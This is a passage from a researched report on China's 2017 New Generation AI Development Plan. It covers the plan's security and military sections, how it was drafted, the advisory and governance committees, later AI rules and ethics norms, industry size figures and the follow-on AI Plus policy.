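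The third chapter has a section on public security, under the heading of a "safe and convenient" society. The drafters want a system of intelligent monitoring, early warning and control that combines sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily features. They describe its use in managing public order, investigating new kinds of crime and countering terrorism as urgent. They also want new AI products for police, better equipment in important public places, and trial zones in suitable cities or neighbourhoods. The same section covers food safety and warnings of earthquakes and floods, another example of how broadly the Plan uses 安全. In nearby passages, they propose using AI to collect evidence and analyse cases in court, and a new "social credit system" that combines AI with blockchain.

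Li Meng said that China's many cameras already let people check what had happened after something went wrong, but an intelligent system could warn managers beforehand. The Plan lists invasions of privacy among the risks of AI, but its public-security section sets no limit on what the police may collect, how long they may keep it or whom they may watch. The supervision section includes penalties for privacy violations in a sentence about industry and companies. In Creemers and colleagues' brief of August 2017, Elsa Kania wrote that the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents, and were trying to predict crimes.

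The Plan also has a section on military use, headed as a call for "military-civilian integration", although Li Meng summarised the task as strengthening AI's support for national security. The State Council wants regular channels between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry. It also wants new-generation AI to support command decisions, war-gaming (which the translation calls "military deduction") and defence equipment, and civilian researchers to join major defence projects. The targets for 2025 include wide use of AI in national defence. The Plan does not mention autonomous weapons or keeping a person in charge of the use of force.

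These two sections present AI as a tool for security, while the fifth chapter treats it as something that needs controlling. Both ideas appear in the opening of the supervision section, where the State Council treats AI as a possible threat to state secrets. The text sets goals for the police and the armed forces but includes almost no safeguards.

### What officials told journalists about risk

A reporter from China News Service raised the subject at the briefing, citing a row over a driverless Baidu car driven on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road. Li Meng answered that AI's development was somewhat uncertain but that its effects on the economy and society were controllable overall. He said machines had put workshop craftsmen out of work and assembly lines had displaced workers in older factories, but in the long run technology had created far more jobs than it destroyed. He added that the government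 would forecast AI's effect on employment and direct training accordingly, and that policies and regulations on ethics would follow "in-depth research".

He gave no estimate of how many Chinese workers might lose their jobs or how long they might wait for new ones, and the Plan contains none either. Its tone is a little less confident than his. It provides for lifelong training and for people who lose their jobs to AI, and it calls for changes to insurance and social assistance.

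In his Xinhua interview the same day, Wang Zhigang called AI a "double-edged sword", like any other new technology. He offered three responses, all from the Plan's fifth chapter: early work on regulation, starting with driverless vehicles and service robots; supervision and evaluation; and training, together with a stronger social safety net.

Li's remarks on strong AI help explain why the officials worried mainly about jobs and privacy. He described three stages of AI. Weak AI improves particular functions with existing technology. Strong AI, the near-human kind generally expected around 2050, would need a breakthrough in brain science. Super AI, an extremely powerful system, would need much further progress in both brain science and brain-inspired computing. On that timetable, strong AI would arrive about 20 years after the Plan's last target date. The Plan does not use any of the three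 terms. It calls for hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but it sets no date for them and attaches no safety measure.

### Was the attention to ethics unusual?

In the second part of the brief, Triolo and Webster called the Plan's recognition that AI needs regulatory, legal and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted". But they cautioned that the rules would reflect the Chinese government's ideology and broader model of governance, so the United States and the European Union should develop approaches based on their own values.

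The praise is fair for a plan whose main purpose was industrial growth. Few plans in 2017 set dates for a system of AI law, and regulators elsewhere later asked for similar tests of explainability and risk. But the American research plan of October 2016 had already devoted one of its seven strategies to the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and another to its safety and security. The Plan's public-security section supports the reservation.

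### Who wrote these passages

The officials and scientists who have described the drafting name no lawyers, ethicists or policy scholars among the participants. None of the Academy's six expert groups was devoted to law or ethics. The names of most of the several hundred participants are unknown, so some may have had such training. DigiChina, which published the translation, says only in *AI Policy and China* that experts across the bureaucracy drafted the Plan.

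The best clue comes from Xu Kuangdi, the academician Li named as leader of the original proposal. In December 2017 he wrote the foreword to *Reconstructing Our Orders* (Jin 2018), a book edited by the president of Shanghai University. Xu recalls advising the Academy's study from March 2016 and signing the proposal with 17 other academicians in May, the month Wu Fei also gives. The Ministry took him on as an adviser when it began planning in September. During these discussions, he writes, "the authorities concerned" repeatedly urged the experts to pay enough attention to AI's effect on human life.

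If Xu remembered correctly, the pressure to consider social effects came at least partly from officials, while the engineers were occupied with theory, technology and standards. This fits Pan's article, which has almost nothing on social effects. But Xu was introducing a book about AI and society, which gave him a reason to stress official interest. He also does not identify the authorities or say who put their concern into writing.

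The book cannot have been a source for the Plan. Shanghai University assembled 92 contributors from science, engineering, law and the humanities, who finished it in five months, by December 2017. Its chapters on ethics, law, employment, safety and international norms closely follow the Plan's list of risks. Li Renhan, the Academy official whom Pan had thanked for help with AI 2.0, headed the book's planning, and the acknowledgements thank both Pan and Li Meng for their support. People close to the drafting did bring in lawyers and philosophers, but the earliest clear evidence of this dates from after the Plan's publication.

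Foreign documents are another possible source. Li Meng said that the drafters had studied other countries' AI plans. The American plan was an obvious model, and the Chinese Plan's call for research on "legal, ethical and social issues" is close to its wording, though scientists had used similar phrases since the human genome project. The drafters had less to draw on within China. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) found that substantive discussion of AI safety and ethics was only emerging there, and pointed to a new book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent.

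Officials, most likely at the Ministry of Science and Technology, probably wrote these passages with foreign plans at hand. That would explain why the passages read as a list of subjects for later study and are much less detailed than the research chapter. A law scholar, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did take part in preparing the State Council's later "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, Zhou said the drafters had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

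## Advisers, rules and results from November 2017 to 2026

The Ministry of Science and Technology began carrying out the Plan on 15 November 2017, four months after its publication. At a launch meeting that day, Wang Zhigang, the Ministry's party secretary and soon to be its minister, announced the 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, which would advise on "major deployments" in AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials also set up the Promotion Office, where representatives of 15 ministries and commissions would coordinate the work.

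### The Strategic Advisory Committee

Pan Yunhe headed the 27-member committee, which included 16 other academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. All six heads of the AI 2.0 study groups were members: Pan himself, Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng and Li Bohu. Chen Chun, whom Pan had thanked in 2016 and who co-wrote the review on big data, was also a member. At least seven members had therefore worked on AI 2.0. The other ten academicians included some from well outside computing, such as the immunologist Cao Xuetao and the urban planner Wu Zhiqiang.

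The list is poor evidence of who wrote the Plan. Wang announced the list after the drafters had finished, the members had a different job, and several hundred experts had contributed to the text. The papers and meetings of 2015 and 2016 are much better evidence for the seven than their seats on the committee. Xu Kuangdi, who led the original proposal, was not a member. He did head a similar committee for Shanghai, where he again outranked Pan, who was a deputy, according to *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019), a notice from the city's economic commission (SHEITC).

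The clearest change from the AI 2.0 study was that the committee included people from companies. Min Wanli came from Alibaba, Wang Haifeng from Baidu, Yao Xing from Tencent, Hu Yu from iFlytek and Yu Kai from the chip company Horizon Robotics. Min told the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* that the committee's job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on developing the AI industry. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek also had an interest in the outcome, since the Ministry chose them that month to run the first national "open innovation platforms", on which a leading company shares its tools in one field with others.

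CSET found Chinese press reports of only one other event that the full committee attended, the Promotion Office's annual work conference on 15 February 2019. No advice from the committee as a body has become public, so its influence is hard to judge.

In October 2019 Li Meng told a Beijing conference that the Ministry had started the major AI project, set up 15 open platforms and supported pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Local governments were to use the zones to demonstrate the technology and try out policies.

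The major AI project also funded safety research. In its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the Ministry offered 560 million yuan, then about 80 million dollars, for 22 tasks for 2020. One task was to develop a theory of AI safety and a platform for verifying it. Researchers were to prove properties of neural networks with at least a million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and to test defences on networks with hundreds of millions. This task responded directly to the Plan's call for testing tools. Another task, which served the Plan's aims for social governance, was to build a system to gather information in more than 20 languages from 100,000 public sources and warn of social risks.

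### Who set up the governance committee

The government turned to a separate, smaller body for ethics, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. Sources disagree about who founded it. New America's *Translation* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), by Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, credit the Ministry. According to the official announcement of the committee's principles, the Promotion Office founded it. The announcement is the better authority, but the disagreement is small because the Promotion Office was inside the Ministry.

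The committee's founding date is also uncertain. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu 2019) gives February 2019, while New America gives March, citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan. The Promotion Office held its work conference in February, so it may have decided on the committee then and assembled it in March.

Xue, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, was also one of the two professors on the Strategic Advisory Committee. New America lists six other members of the governance committee. Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were AI researchers, and Gao Qiqi came from a university of politics and law. Zhou Bowen represented the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi represented the facial-recognition company Megvii. The sixth was Li Renhan, the former Academy official who had helped Pan with AI 2.0 and then planned Shanghai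 University's book on AI and society. Li links the engineers' 2016 study to the 2019 ethics work, as does Huang, who co-wrote the AI 2.0 review on cross-media analysis with Gao Wen.

### From principles to norms

The committee published eight principles on 17 June 2019, after an online call for suggestions, expert discussions and a round of consultation. The principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

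Two of the principles go beyond the Plan. Under safety and controllability, the committee asks that AI systems steadily become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that people eventually be able to audit and trace them. "Controllable" here describes the AI systems themselves, whereas in the Plan it more likely described AI's effects on society. Under agile governance, the committee wants continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, which the Plan mentioned only in an unexplained phrase about "robot alienation".

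Daly and colleagues note that the principles, like similar guidelines elsewhere, lacked legal force. The committee's ethical norms, issued on 25 September 2021 expressly to carry out the Plan, also lack legal force. They set six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. People must be able to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time or shut the system down. The norms make humans "the ultimately responsible entities", which removes some of the doubt the Plan left about whether a machine might be a legal subject. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the committee provided no means of enforcement and no penalties.

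Xue defended the norms on practical grounds. He said in an interview published by Tsinghua University that if people ignore small problems, the problems may build up until all of society opposes a technology and it cannot develop further. He called innovation and governance two wheels that drive AI forward together. This is close to the Plan's reasoning, in which ethical rules exist to promote AI's development.

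Gao Wen, a member of the Strategic Advisory Committee, wanted more than voluntary norms. In a 2021 paper in an Academy journal, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao proposed extending regulation in stages as the technology advanced, combining ethics with law and policy, and allowing enough public debate about AI safety.

### How the binding rules came from other agencies

Most of the binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which the Plan's chapter on responsibilities does not mention. The table lists the main documents by the date they were issued or took effect.

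| Date | Document | Lead body | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Eight governance principles | Governance committee | Voluntary |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | Governance committee | Voluntary |
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Cyberspace Administration | Binding |
| November 2022 | Shenzhen AI industry regulation | City legislature | Binding in Shenzhen |
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", including deepfakes | Cyberspace Administration | Binding |
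| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration | Binding |
| December 2023 | Trial measures on ethics review in science | Ministry of Science and Technology | Binding, on trial |
| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-made content | Cyberspace Administration | Binding |
| April 2026 | AI ethics review guideline | Industry ministry | On trial |

The internet regulator took the lead because recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots all put content in front of the public, and it was already responsible for online content. The 2023 measures require a security assessment for generative services that could influence public opinion, and they forbid output that threatens state power. They therefore cover 安全 (safety or security) in both the political and technical senses. The Ministry of Science and Technology was one of six other bodies that signed them.

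The Ministry kept the lead on research ethics for a while, but later lost part of that too. In 2023 the Party reorganised science policy and moved the Ministry's planning for high-tech industry to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which issued the 2026 guideline on AI ethics review with nine other departments. Reviewers are to assess systems before and during deployment for fairness, reliability and effect on human well-being, according to CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence*. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), described the guideline as an extension of the country's ethics system for science and technology.

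It is doubtful whether all this counts as carrying out the Plan. In a speech in March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, listed the principles, the norms and the generative AI measures as parts of one effort under the Plan. But the 2023 measures are based on the laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was also a more pressing reason to regulate chatbots than a deadline set in 2017.

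Shenzhen's legislature passed a general AI regulation in August 2022, which shows that lawmakers could write such a statute. The regulation mainly promotes the industry, and only the sixth of its seven chapters deals with governance. The national legislature had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025, though that October it added an article to the Cybersecurity Law that supports AI research and calls for better ethical norms and risk monitoring. China came fairly close to the Plan's legal goal for 2025, with a working set of rules, mostly from ministries, and one article in a national law.

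### The targets in yuan

The official figures for the core AI industry don't form a consistent series. On 15 September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister of industry, said that the industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019 and included more than 2,600 companies, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That was about a third of the 150 billion yuan the State Council wanted for 2020, so the industry would have had to triple in one year, during the pandemic, to meet the target.

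iiMedia Research's *2025年中国智能硬件市场发展状况与用户行为调查数据*, a commercial survey, nevertheless puts the 2020 figure at 150 billion and forecasts 400 billion for 2025. Both numbers match the Plan's targets exactly. The firm more likely copied them than measured them, so they do not show that China met the 2020 target.

According to official figures, China far exceeded its 2025 target. On 5 March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan and the number of companies at over 6,200, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The yuan figure is three times the 2025 target and already above the trillion yuan planned for 2030.

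The two official figures can hardly measure the same thing. They imply growth of about 69% a year for six years, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, reports growth of only 24% for 2024 in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). Average revenue per company would also have risen almost tenfold, from about 20 million yuan to more than 190 million. A wider definition of "core" probably explains much of the increase, although large language models also created a new business in those years.

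Estimates differ even for a single year. CAICT puts the industry above 900 billion yuan in 2024. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the capital's core AI industry was worth nearly 350 billion yuan that year and made up half the national total, which implies about 700 billion nationally. Both figures are well over 400 billion, so the 2025 target was met a year early on the definitions now in use. Nobody can check the result against the original meaning, because the State Council never defined the category in 2017.

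The industry ministry had set goals that were easier to test products against. In a three-year action plan of December 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry called for Chinese speech recognition to be 96% accurate on average by 2020, face-recognition systems that detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes, and chips capable of 128 trillion operations a second.

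### Chinese and American models

By late 2026 China had met the Plan's technical goal for 2025, that some technologies and applications would lead the world. The clearest example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese, and Li Lecheng said that China ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the previous year. China is still some way from the 2030 goal of leading overall. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind them.

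Simple counts make China look stronger than this. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that Chinese developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40%. Such a count treats weak and strong models equally. The same report said China had only 26% of the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars.

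CAICT was more careful in its assessment at the end of 2025. It placed models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu among the world's leading language models, alongside those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But it observed that Chinese models with a trillion parameters had not produced a leap like that of OpenAI's o1, an earlier model trained to reason at length.

The 2025 goals also included major breakthroughs in basic theory. The strongest candidate in CAICT's report is GRPO, a training method from DeepSeek. A model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, which removes the need for a second model to judge each answer. CAICT calls it the most widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning in large models. GRPO is an important advance in method, though perhaps not the kind of basic theory the Plan's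 drafters had in mind.

### How much did the Plan cause?

The case for a large effect is weakest for language models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research, and Alibaba and ByteDance had their own money. The major AI project funded some work on language, but in its call for 2020 the Ministry wanted models built on knowledge graphs, which are structured stores of facts. It planned at most four such projects, with no more than two institutions in each. The successful models were instead very large networks trained on enormous amounts of text, which cost far more than such grants could cover.

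The Plan probably mattered more in local government. The State Council had told every province that AI was a national priority, and the pilot zones gave cities a reason to compete. In *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts and concluded that wide adoption and competition between regional clusters for talent and capital had driven AI in China, mainly in consumer services. They also put government, including regional and local government, at the centre of their model. Much of their evidence predates 2020, so their account explains the years just after the Plan better than the later boom.

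Even there, it is hard to tell how much the Plan contributed. Shao (2026), in *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望*, treats AI development as one of several policies that reinforced "Made in China 2025", the programme to upgrade manufacturing. The National Development and Reform Commission also had its own AI scheme before the Plan. Without the Plan, Chinese companies would probably still have built strong models, but cities would have had less reason to subsidise AI so early and so widely.

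### "AI Plus" and the Plan's present standing

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which is now the government's main guide to using AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These goals are for the use of AI, whereas the Plan's goals were for output in yuan and leadership in research.

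The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI Plus and very probably led the drafting, with advice from outside experts such as the law scholar Zhou Hui. The name also recalls the Commission's 2016 "Internet Plus" scheme. The Ministry of Science and Technology has a smaller role in AI Plus than it had in the Plan.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has even higher authority. Xi Jinping headed the group that drafted the Party's recommendations for the plan, which the Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The recommendations call for carrying out AI Plus in full. In March 2026 the government promised the legislature large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and new AI computing clusters.

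The State Council has not withdrawn the Plan, and its goals for 2030 formally remain. In practice, new policy is now based on AI Plus and the five-year plan, and by the official count the core industry has already passed its one remaining numerical target. Pan's terminology is also dated. In his 2024 speech, Wu Zhaohui, a former president of Pan's university, described AI 2.0 as the deep learning stage and said that large models were now bringing in AI 3.0.

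Pan spoke in 2025 about combining specialised models into general ones, and in 2026 about his student years. Members of the two committees have had more visible roles in industry and safety research. Yu Kai's Horizon Robotics is developing chips for cars and robots, according to CAICT. Zhou Bowen, who represented JD.com on the governance committee in 2019, later became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. The governance committee had written one sentence on that subject in 2019.
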